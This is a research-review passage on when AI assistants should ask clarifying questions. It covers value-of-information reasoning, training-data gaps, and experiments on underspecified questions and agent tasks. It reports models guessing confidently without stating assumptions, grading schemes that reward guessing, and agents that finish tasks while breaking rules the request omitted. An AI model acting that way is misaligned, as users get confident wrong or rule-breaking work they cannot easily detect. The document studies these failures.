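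Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) turn this into a general rule in *Value of Information*. They take the expected result of acting after the answer, then subtract the expected result of acting now and the burden of asking. For the slides, this comes to 6 − 2 = 4 minutes saved.

REVOIR uses the same idea, and its results suggest that many questions aren't worth asking. In a simulated kitchen where users had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, a version of REVOIR without example users satisfied almost as many preferences as an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions. On ambiguous factual questions, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty, regardless of whether doing so would change the answer, were about as accurate as REVOIR. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

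### How a coverage gap hides the need to ask

The rule also shows how gaps in training data can lead to misread requests. Suppose a model's training data come mostly from firms where people make slides only for each other. Its prior for the client's review might then be 6% instead of a third, and the same calculation would give the client reading a probability of about 0.03. The model would estimate that guessing wastes 0.03 × 30 = 0.9 minutes on average, less than the 2 minutes a question takes, so it wouldn't ask. But the client reading is right for 20% of managers in this position, so guessing actually wastes an average of 6 minutes.

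Filling the coverage gap would raise the probability the model gives to the client's review from 0.03 to 0.2. The team's review would still be its best guess, but its estimate of the chance that this guess is wrong would now be high enough for it to ask. More data can therefore prevent some misreadings of ambiguous requests without improving the model's best guess, provided that the model acts on its uncertainty.

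Overestimating the chance of the client reading does less harm, because the model may ask a needless question but wastes at most 2 minutes. The loss from underestimating it has no such limit, because it grows with the seriousness of the mistake. High stakes give some protection. Even at an estimate of 0.03, the rule recommends asking once a mistake would waste more than 67 minutes. But if the model never considers the client's review, it won't ask about it, however high the stakes.

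LookOut could have had a similar problem with its prior. It initially learned from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to scheduling. An even split shows what scheduling emails look like, but not how common they are in a particular person's inbox. Horvitz designed the program to keep learning by recording which emails led its user to open the calendar.

### What the rule takes for granted

The rule depends on a good estimate of the chance that a guess is wrong. A model is *calibrated* if the things it gives an 80% probability turn out to be true about 80% of the time. Dong and colleagues tested calibration with two guessing games, in which a model could ask questions before naming an animal or diagnosing a patient. A correct diagnosis earned ten times as many points as correctly naming an animal, so a good estimate mattered more for diagnoses. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were reasonably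 calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses.

Even so, the method matched or beat the best of the tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across all tasks. It did worse when the penalty for each question was high. At the highest penalty, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored −0.96 with the method, while asking nothing would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should average at least 0, since it can always ask nothing. Gemini probably overestimated how much the answers would help.

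These are 2025 models, and newer ones may estimate better, but more reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini without REVOIR and set its reasoning effort above low, it asked very few questions. They think the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether it needed more information.

The rule also assumes that the user can answer. The manager surely knows which review they meant, but may not know whether the slides should use last quarter's figures or the restated ones. Suppose the odds and the times involved are the same as for the choice of review. If the chance that the manager knows the answer is $k$, asking saves $6k$ minutes on average, before subtracting the time the question takes, so it is worth asking only if $k$ is above one third.

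Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *LHAW* that users with complex tasks may not know which details are necessary. Experiments rarely capture this. Both Pu and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had a language model play the user and gave it the missing information, so their results probably overstate how much asking helps with real people.

Finally, the burden of a question varies. Pu and colleagues say that asking during a long task interrupts the person, delays the work and, if it happens too often, erodes trust, but they didn't measure these effects. Dong and colleagues applied the same penalty to every question, which they acknowledge is a simplification. If the first question takes the manager 2 minutes and each later one takes a minute more than the last, the fifth takes 6 minutes. Asking which review the manager meant would then save no time overall if it came fifth. An assistant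 with several doubts should therefore start with the question that would save the most time, or put several into one message.

Models can adjust how often they ask questions to how available the user is, at least roughly. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 tasks with missing details. In 300 attempts, it asked 266 questions when the prompt described the user as sitting with it and waiting to help, and 124 when the prompt described a busy executive. The questions raised its score by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The 142 extra questions therefore added only 8.9 points, less than half as much per question as the 124 put to the executive. They may still have been worth asking, since the user was waiting to help.

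### Alternatives to asking

An assistant can often state its guess instead of guessing silently or asking a question. It could make the slides and begin its reply with "These are for the team's review." A manager who reads this can correct a wrong guess immediately, instead of finding out on Friday morning. If this reduces the time lost to a wrong guess from 30 minutes to 5, guessing loses 1 minute on average and is better than asking.

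That depends on the manager reading the note. If they don't notice one mistake in ten until the meeting, where it wastes an hour, the average mistake wastes 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 60 = 10.5 minutes. Guessing then loses 2.1 minutes on average, so asking is slightly better again.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested what happens when users can correct an answer afterwards. When they could, REVOIR, run on a small Llama model, asked fewer questions and took less of the user's effort, even counting the corrections. But the simulated user was set up to correct every answer that missed its intent. People often don't notice when an answer does, and the method would need to allow for that.

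A model can also give several answers, which works well when they are short. Someone who asks for the richest club in "the championship" can easily read one line for each of two leagues. But the manager would take longer to look through two full sets of slides than to answer a question. The number of versions also grows quickly, since five separate doubts with two possibilities each would require 32.

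The assistant can also look for the answer itself. Pu and colleagues point out that agents can sometimes infer a missing detail by exploring their surroundings, such as by listing the files in a folder. Suppose the assistant opens the invitation to the team's review and finds a request for slides from the report. If such a request is ten times as likely when the manager means that meeting, the odds in favour of the team reading rise from 4:1 to 40:1. Guessing then wastes only about 0.7 minutes on average, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. Looking things up takes none of the manager's time, although it may mean giving the assistant access to more of their email.

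If the assistant is still unsure which reading is right, it can start with a step that is useful on either reading or easy to undo. Both sets of slides may need the same charts, so it could make those first and show them to the manager with an outline. For uncertain programs, Horvitz recommended "doing less" but doing it correctly. If LookOut couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it showed the user the whole week and let them choose.

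Some actions can't be broken up in this way. Microsoft's design guideline *Scope services when in doubt* gives the example of an assistant that makes phone calls and can't tell which person the user wants to call. A call to the wrong person can't be undone, and the question "Do you mean Bill G. or Bill C.?" takes a few seconds to answer.

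## Studies of training data and of what training rewards

A model may misread a request because it has never learned what "NBM" means on a ward note, or because it doesn't detect that "the team" could refer to more than one group. To find out how training contributes to these failures, some researchers count or edit the documents a model learns from and then check what it gets wrong. Others study what training and testing reward, which affects whether a model asks for clarification when it is able to.

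### Rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how often the facts behind quiz questions appeared in models' training text. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method was rough, since only a third of the documents they checked by hand contained enough to answer the question. Accuracy still rose clearly with the count. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of questions correctly when the count was about 10 and more than 55% when it was 10,000.

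That correlation might arise because questions about rare facts are harder. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so their accuracy doesn't show how hard the facts are to remember. As a stronger test, Kandpal and colleagues trained a smaller model on a web corpus, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. The second model was much less accurate than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few.

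Adding more web text may not fill these gaps. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by how many relevant documents each had in each of five text collections, and the rankings were very similar, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in the others, so a developer who adds another collection mostly gets more text about subjects the training data already covers.

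Frontier models have since learned much more of the long tail, at least the part covered by Wikipedia. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 Wikipedia facts to distinguish whether a model that answers wrongly never stored the fact or stored it but failed to recall it when asked. To test storage, they gave the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and checked whether it could supply the fact. To test recall, they asked about the fact in several ways without the article.

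Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. But without first reasoning in writing, it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning first helped more with the rare facts and cut this gap from about 21 points to 12.5.

So a current model may well have stored the meaning of "NBM" and still fail to recall it when reading a three-word note that lacks the term's usual context. Training on more ward notes might help, but so might giving the model more time to reason. These results are correlations, since Calderon and colleagues compared pages by popularity and did not change the training data.

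Reasoning helps much less with facts that a model hasn't stored. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) tested Gemma-4-12B, a small open model, on a large set of facts in English and Arabic. With reasoning switched on, the share of facts it knew rose from 10.0% to 11.7% in English and from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic, while the share it didn't know stayed above 75% in both languages. In Arabic, the model did about twice as much reasoning on facts it didn't know as on facts it knew.

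Rarity can make a model's answers less complete without making them much less accurate. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measured how much GPT-5.4 could produce about people, places and other things at three levels of prominence. The model gave 24% of the reference facts for the most obscure group and 39% for the most prominent, but the share of its statements that were correct barely changed (76% and 79%).

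*CommonWhy* (2026) tests models on why-questions that combine common sense with facts about particular people or things. OpenAI's o3 scored 67.9% on questions about obscure subjects and 68.5% on questions about well-known ones. Both sets used the same common-sense principles, so they differed mainly in how familiar the subjects were. The similar scores are what one would expect of a model that has learned a general way of reasoning and can apply it to a name it has seldom seen.

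### Rare names, places and speakers

Working out which person or place a name refers to is more like interpreting a request than answering a quiz question is. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on this task in several languages and found that they did much worse on subjects with sparse database entries and Wikipedia pages in few languages. The drop was larger than studies based on page views would suggest. For example, a festival that millions of people attend may have a widely read page in one language and no page in the others.

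Reasoning alone made no significant difference on these rare subjects, but reasoning combined with a Wikipedia search did. Search improved the results of a model with 8 billion parameters by 3.8% overall and by 18.8% on subjects with sparse entries. Failures of the search itself accounted for 72% of the remaining errors. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that search systems which match text by meaning also do worse on rare subjects. If an assistant looks up a name instead of asking the user about it, search will therefore help least when the name is unfamiliar.

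Training data also affects what a model assumes when a request names no place. Suppose someone in Melbourne asks when to plant out tomatoes, and 95% of the gardening advice in the training data is for the northern hemisphere. The model answers "May", which is right for most users but is late autumn in Melbourne. If 5% of users live in the southern hemisphere, the model is wrong for all of them even though its overall error rate is only 5%. The model couldn't learn where this gardener lives from more gardening pages, but it might from the account's location setting.

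Speech recognition errors can change a spoken request before the model interprets it. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues reported in *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* that commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft made about 35 errors per 100 words for Black American speakers and 19 for white American speakers. If errors were independent, the systems would transcribe all six words of "send the report to the team" correctly about 8% of the time for the Black speakers and 28% for the white speakers. These percentages only illustrate how word errors add up, because real errors cluster and the recordings were of interviews, which are harder to transcribe than short commands.

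The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, which suggests that the cause was pronunciation rather than vocabulary or grammar. Koenecke and colleagues suspected that the systems had learned from too little Black speech, but they couldn't test this by changing the training data because the companies kept it private. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) found in *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* that African American users had difficulty getting speech systems to recognise what they wanted, and that the failures made them feel like outsiders.

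If missing recordings are the cause, more recordings should help, because the speaker did say what they wanted.

### Changing the data to change a reading

The most direct way to test whether data cause misreadings is to edit the data and train again. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2, an open model whose developers publish its training data and copies of the model saved during training. The researchers took a copy from early in training, altered the next batch of documents and repeated that stretch of training.

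The researchers first tested facts that the model had learned during that stretch of training. Replacing the documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", lowered accuracy on those facts and left accuracy on others almost unchanged. But accuracy on the targeted facts was still 31 to 67 percentage points above what the model would have scored by always giving the most common answer. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either half, which meant changing between 17% and 44% of the batch. A model can therefore learn a fact even when the most obvious documents are missing, which makes it hard to predict from a search of the data what a model will learn.

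Nadkarni and colleagues also studied how a model misreads pronouns, using sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", in which "she" most plausibly means the developer. They chose sentences that the model read correctly when the pronoun fitted the stereotype for the profession and wrongly when it didn't. They then swapped "he" and "she" in the documents that mentioned those professions. After training on the edited documents, the model relied less on the stereotype.

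This is good evidence that training data shape a default reading, because the reading changed when the documents did. D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, compared versions of BERT that differed only in their random seeds. The models here were small and early in training, so the effect on a finished assistant could be weaker.

### Preference training and questions

A model may have enough knowledge to identify a request as unclear and still answer immediately, because training has favoured immediate answers. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) looked for this behaviour in transcripts of emotional support, English lessons and appeals for charity, where a good listener asks questions. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the expert's message.

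They then counted grounding acts, their term for clarifying questions, follow-up questions and short acknowledgements such as "I see". The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the human ones to contain them. The teachers asked a clarifying question in 3.8% of their messages, and the model in 0.6%. In the support conversations, humans asked one in 3.1% of their messages, and GPT-3.5 never did.

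To find out where the gap came from, Shaikh and colleagues trained an open model, Mistral 7B, and tested it at intervals. Training on example dialogues made no clear difference to how well the model's grounding acts matched those of humans, but the match got worse as preference training continued. A likely reason is that 13.8% of the preferred responses in the preference data contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones.

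The experiment varied the amount of preference training, so it shows that this training had an effect, but not that the shortage of questions among preferred responses caused it. Testing that would take a second run with the imbalance removed. The experiment measured whether the model used each act where people did, and that match can worsen even if the model asks no fewer questions. Clarifying questions made up 0.5% of the model's messages before preference training and 0.9% after, too few to tell whether the rate had changed.

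The preferences in that dataset were also synthetic, but Shaikh and colleagues found a similar decline in models trained on real human ratings, where grounding acts became 7% to 12% less frequent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) offers the related explanation that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. If one reply to "write me a cover letter" is a letter and the other is a question about the job, the letter looks more useful unless the rater imagines the rest of the conversation.

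In a follow-up, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) found in logs of real chats that AI assistants clarified in 2% of their turns. Human assistants in booking conversations used for comparison also clarified in 2% of theirs, so the low rate alone isn't evidence of a fault. The users' behaviour is better evidence, because they corrected the AI systems in 18% of their turns and the human assistants in only 3%, although a hotel booking is easier to understand than many of the requests in the chat logs.

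Shaikh and colleagues also made a test from 1,740 opening messages in the logs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models of that period asked no question on 96% of the messages that needed none, but asked the appropriate kind of question on only 2% of the rest. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing a clarifying question, though many people who ask it would be happy with a list of causes.

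### Grading that rewards a guess

Benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, can also discourage questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep making things up partly because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed graded this way. If a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right, guessing scores 0.3 points on average, while saying "I don't know" or asking a clarifying question scores 0. Guessing would still score higher on average if the chance were only 1%.

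They propose that each test should state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's guess is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses one point, so the 30% guess scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 and the model does better by not answering.

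This would discourage bad guesses, but a clarifying question would still score no more than "I don't know". A question can score higher only if the test provides a reply and lets the model try again. The last row of the table assumes that the model is right 90% of the time once it has the missing detail.

| How the test is graded | Average score for guessing | Average score for asking |
|---|---|---|
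| 1 point if right, otherwise 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 point if right, −1 if wrong, 0 for no answer | −0.4 | 0 |
| The test answers the question, then gives 1 point if the final answer is right | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Kalai and colleagues focus mainly on invented facts and say that misread requests fall outside their definition of an error. In their example, a user asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Nobody could identify the mistake from the question and answer alone. The argument about incentives still applies, because the grading gives no credit for asking which kind of phone the user meant.

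The arithmetic shows what a model should do to get the highest score, but not that existing models guess for this reason. Kalai and colleagues didn't test this by training the same model under two grading schemes. Benchmarks also affect training only indirectly, through what developers choose to improve. The link is more direct when developers train a model on maths problems and reward each correct final answer, because training then uses much the same scoring as the test.

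### Noticing that a request is open

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing the effect of that kind of training. They gave 20 models questions that nobody could answer properly as written. One question was how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, with no mention of the dog's weight. A model passed if it pointed out the problem, asked for the missing detail or said it didn't know. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones, so this ability doesn't seem to improve with size as knowledge of rare facts does.

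Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training, to see where the failure arises. Training on example dialogues and then on preferences made the model better at handling most kinds of unanswerable question. This contrasts with the results from Mistral and suggests that the effect of preference training depends on which responses are preferred in the data. The final stage, which rewarded correct answers to maths problems and other checkable tasks, made the model worse at declining to answer, as one would expect from the argument about grading.

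Despite the early improvement on other questions, the model became worse at spotting questions with a missing detail, like the one about the dog, with a sharp drop during the training on example dialogues. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the dialogues contained few prompts of this kind. This is a guess, since they didn't add such prompts and train the model again.

If they are right, this is also a coverage gap, in which the training data lacks examples of an assistant noticing that it needs more information. Adding such examples could therefore reduce misreadings. A developer can also change the reward, as in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026).

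Extra reasoning made models worse at handling missing information in this study. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which their developers had made them. The reasoning models held back from answering 24% less often on average, and they often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning expressed uncertainty more often than their final answers did. When a model expressed uncertainty in its reasoning but still gave a definite answer, it had detected the problem in some form, so training it to recognise more unclear requests wouldn't have been enough.

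These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but GPT-5.4-mini also asked very few questions when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort in 2026.

On obscure subjects, a model may miss a second possibility entirely. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 models on 1,094 questions about little-known matters on which sources disagree. On such questions, a model can present one account as settled and leave out the other. Because developers mostly don't disclose their training data, the study used a public corpus to estimate how often each account appears in it, so its findings about exposure are correlations. Similarly, one meaning of a request may be so rare in the training data that the model gives it almost no weight, and rewarding the model for asking clarifying questions wouldn't help much in that case.

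## Experiments that remove information from questions and tasks

To measure what a missing detail costs, researchers can give a model the same item twice, once complete and once without the detail. In a simulated office, they might first ask an assistant to "send Thursday's version of the report to my four direct reports" and later to "send the report to the team". Both times, the assistant succeeds only if those four people receive Thursday's version. If $s_i$ is its success on item $i$, the average effect over $n$ items is

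$$\text{effect} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^{\text{complete}} - s_i^{\text{reduced}}\right)$$

Pairing matters because unclear requests may also be harder in other ways. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about Watson and colleagues' analysis of real queries, which linked missing information to invented answers. A paired test compares the same item with and without the information, so the item's difficulty is the same in both versions.

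The original answer stands in for what the user meant, so a response that suits another reading counts as wrong, however sensible it is.

Suppose that leaving out the recipient raises the failure rate by 40 percentage points and that 5% of real requests leave it out. These omissions then add 2 points to the overall failure rate. A paired experiment can measure the 40-point increase but not how often real requests omit the recipient, because the researchers choose what to remove.

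### Quiz questions without their subject

Sadi and colleagues took 142 factual questions from standard quiz and exam sets and removed the person or thing each one was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?", and the correct answer stayed the same. At the end of May 2026, they gave both versions to five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

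The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer on 33.7% of the shortened questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0% of those answers were wrong, compared with 39.1% for the complete questions. These two rates aren't quite comparable, because the models in effect selected which shortened questions to answer. In the 469 cases where a model answered both versions, it got only the complete version right in 97 and only the shortened version right in 20, so accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on the shortened questions.

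Across all questions, including those the models didn't answer, correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%, but wrong answers also fell slightly, from 38.5% to 34.5%. So the models probably avoided many errors by asking questions of their own.

When the models guessed the subject of a shortened question, their answers rarely gave users any reason to suspect it. Only 27 of the 471 answers to shortened questions (5.7%) stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Wrong answers to shortened questions included a hedge such as "I think" or "might" 27.3% of the time, compared with 22.3% for wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

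Some of the errors on complete questions occurred because fourteen questions referred to multiple-choice options that the prompt didn't include. With those questions excluded, the error rate rose from 34.1% on complete questions to 48.8% when the subject was missing.

Two of the researchers scored the models' replies and agreed on 92.5% of the factual ones they both saw, but both had mistakenly marked plain requests for more information as wrong answers. Before the analysis, the team relabelled 247 replies, 238 of which were responses to shortened questions. The relabelled replies made up almost all the requests for clarification in the results, so the original labels would have put the rate of such requests near zero.

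Every prompt told the model to answer "accurately and concisely", which may also have discouraged questions. All five models asked at similar rates, between 31.7% and 35.9%, but guessing increased errors more for some than for others. Gemma 3 27B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 60.0%, while Nemotron 3 Super's rose only from 40.7% to 43.5%.

### Recognising ambiguity without acting on it

A model that guesses may still be able to tell that a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested this on 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset in which people marked which questions have several valid answers. For example, "Who played Annie?" has several because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films.

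When Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most of them recognised roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they told the models to answer the same questions, the models nearly always did. The Claude models asked for clarification most often, on up to about 5% of the ambiguous questions.

The gap is large, but the models recognise ambiguity less well than their scores on ambiguous questions suggest. Most of them did noticeably worse on clear questions, which they often called ambiguous. Asking whether a question is ambiguous suggests that it might be, and a model that usually answers yes will catch most of the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and was right about roughly 90% of the clear questions but at most 27% of the ambiguous ones.

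Not every ambiguous question in this dataset calls for clarification. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* notes that the annotators used Wikipedia to list every plausible answer, so even slight differences in meaning count as ambiguity. A model that answers the most likely reading of a question will often satisfy the person who asked it.

Su and Cardie also gave the models relevant Wikipedia passages. Average accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages made the questions look answerable. An assistant that looks something up instead of asking could therefore find a good source for the wrong reading and become less likely to notice the other one.

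All ten models were already old when the study appeared in May 2026. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and included two Claude 3.5 models and two small Qwen2.5 models. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often current models ask for clarification, though the five newer models that Sadi and colleagues tested also guessed about two thirds of the time.

### Putting the missing detail back

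Researchers can also start with an unclear question and add what it lacks. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* did this with 3,824 questions from four popular benchmarks. A small model, Qwen3-4B, first classified each question as clear or underspecified. It labeled as underspecified 15.9% of the questions in TriviaQA and 53.4% of those in FRAMES, a set of questions that take several steps of reasoning. These shares are rough, because the model agreed with existing human labels only 71% of the time, or 77% on a smaller set that a linguist had checked.

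GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash then rewrote the underspecified questions, and each answered the other's versions. Scores, which measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the expected answer, rose in every case but one. GPT-4o's score rose from 34.6% to 51.8% on HotpotQA, and Gemini's rose from 37.1% to 46.5% on FRAMES, but Gemini's score on TriviaQA fell from 76.0% to 74.4%.

The rewriting model had access to the correct answers, so it could have added hints as well as missing context. The researchers checked that the new questions shared few words with the answers, but a hint can narrow the possibilities without using the answer's words. Having the model rewrite the clear questions with the same access to answers would have shown how much hints contribute. The researchers describe their result as an upper bound.

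Some of the original "errors" may also be faults in the answer key. For the question in the title, the benchmark's answer is Manchester City, and GPT-4o answered Leicester City. Manchester City has never played in the English league called the Championship, while Leicester City has. Another question, about who wrote "The Wedding March", gives "Here Comes the Bride" as another name for it, but Mendelssohn wrote the first and Wagner the second. Gemini answered Wagner, and the benchmark counted it wrong.

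*What Users Leave Unsaid* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2026) uses 653 questions that users themselves had left incomplete, collected with photographs or screenshots from Korean online forums. In one, somebody has taken a hook off the ceiling and asks how to remove the part that's left. GPT-5.1 rewrote each question to spell out what the person meant, in this case a metal fitting from a white ceiling hanger, and three people checked the rewrites.

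The rewritten questions raised GPT-5's score from 48.0% to 57.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 48.5% to 56.7%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano's from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search, which is of limited use to a model that hasn't worked out what "this" refers to, raised GPT-5's score by 7.6 points, compared with 9.6 for rewriting.

But the rewriting also described things that were visible in the picture, and for a question about three baby dragons it added the name of the video game, *Genshin Impact*. A person who knew the game might have found the original question clear. Part of the gain, perhaps most of it for GPT-5 Nano, may therefore come from help with recognising images. The low scores on the original questions also aren't typical of forum questions, because Choi and colleagues had discarded those that three earlier models answered well.

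### Research reports that answer a different question

A misreading is fairly easy to spot in the short answer to a quiz question, but harder to spot in a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* tested three research agents: GPT-5.4 with search tools, and two smaller models trained for research, DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch.

To choose realistic omissions, the researchers collected queries that three junior scientists had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. In 176 cases, the final query contained information missing from the first. The first query left out the scope, such as a period or population, in 45% of cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The researchers then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three benchmarks.

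On ResearchQA, which scores answers against a checklist for each question, GPT-5.4 scored 0.61 with complete questions. Its score fell to 0.47 without the scope, 0.45 without the technical terms, and 0.22 when the researchers removed every important detail. A single omission lowered scores less on the other two benchmarks, and on one of them GPT-5.4's drop could have been due to chance.

One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that helps blood to clot, as a treatment for bleeding after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention the operation, DR Tulu's report mainly covered the drug's use in patients who cough up blood, and its score halved from 0.83 to 0.42.

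Judging by their citations, the agents did not fabricate more when details were missing. With all the details removed, 68.8% of GPT-5.4's cited sources supported its claims, compared with 70.9% for complete questions. DR Tulu's share was about 51% in both cases. Checking the references would therefore not have revealed that a report was about the wrong thing. These results suggest that misreading a question and inventing facts are separate problems, although they don't cover claims without a citation.

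The researchers also traced the words in each search the agents made. When the scope was missing, fewer words came from the user's question, and more were absent from the question, the earlier searches and the retrieved documents. The researchers attribute these words to what the model had learned in training. That fits a default reading, though some of the change is unavoidable because a shorter question has fewer words to borrow. The agents also changed direction more often and found more new documents, but they didn't draw more on those documents in later searches.

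DR Tulu and Tongyi DeepResearch asked for clarification on at most 2% of the questions that had lost every important detail. GPT-5.4 did so on 13% to 18%. Even if all of its clarification requests on ResearchQA scored zero, its remaining reports would average only about 0.26.

Agents that stated an assumption usually lost more points than agents that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents may state assumptions mainly when a question is especially unclear, so this result doesn't show that stating one is harmful. Some of the lost points also reflect the experiment's design, because a question without its scope can still be a good broad question, and a broad report is a reasonable response to it.

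### Agents that carry out tasks

Pu and colleagues tried to exclude cases where the shortened request was a different, valid task. They discarded an item if an agent reached the same result in every attempt and a model used as a judge rated that result as fulfilling the shortened request. One of their examples of missing context is "Send the report to the team", without specifying which team.

Pu and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, and counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. The model succeeded on all the complete tasks, 60.5% of those with one detail removed, and 38.7% of those with two removed. When it was given a tool to question a simulated user, the last two rates rose to 73.7% and 80.6%.

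When Opus could ask the user questions, it scored 7 points higher on tasks with two gaps than on tasks with one. The difference could be chance, because the figures come from different sets of tasks, about 38 with one gap and 62 with two. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user had more information to give when there were two gaps. Two gaps may also be easier to notice.

Much of the drop comes from how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that the main models could do when no information was missing, so the starting point was 100%. They then chose the omissions so that half were ones that had caused every attempt in a trial run to fail. On that half, Opus succeeded on 14% of tasks without the tool and 70% with it. On the fifth of tasks where the trial agents had reliably inferred the missing detail, Opus succeeded on 90% without asking anything.

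The models differed widely in how readily they asked. The first three columns of figures show how often each model used the tool at least once. The last two show how often a judge model found unnecessary or missing questions in runs where the agent asked something.

| Model | Asked: tool use | Asked: office work | Asked: code repair | Asked too much | Asked too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 38% | 21% |
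| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not tested | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 12% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 8% | 31% |

GPT-5.2 asked the most questions on the tool-use tasks and gained the least per question, but asking helped it more in code repair, where it went from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of code repair runs and stayed at 79%. The Gemini models asked less often than the last column suggests, because it leaves out runs in which they asked nothing.

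Sonnet asked at a rate of 79% for office work and 11% for code, which shows that a model's tendency to ask can vary with the kind of work. Code often contains clues to what the user wants, and more of the omissions in the coding tasks were harmless. Sonnet still seems to have relied on the code too much. On the coding tasks with the most serious omissions, access to the user raised Sonnet's success rate only from 45% to 48%, while GPT-5.2's rose from zero to 71%.

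*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that includes models from the second half of 2026. It has 48 tasks, each written in one complete version and six reduced versions. The reduced versions make the goal, the context or the rules ambiguous, or leave them out. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, two DeepSeek V4 models and GLM-5.3 in four *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its context. They ran every version of each task three times with every combination of model and harness, for a total of 20,160 runs.

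| State of the request | Finished the task | Kept to the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Rules ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Rules missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row is partly a result of the test's design. The scoring enforces rules that the request no longer mentions, and the tasks include tools that make those rules easy to break, so the agent can hardly be blamed for every violation. Still, the agents finished these tasks as often as the complete ones. A user can usually see that work is unfinished when the request leaves out a goal, but when it leaves out a rule, the user may accept the finished work without knowing how the agent did it.

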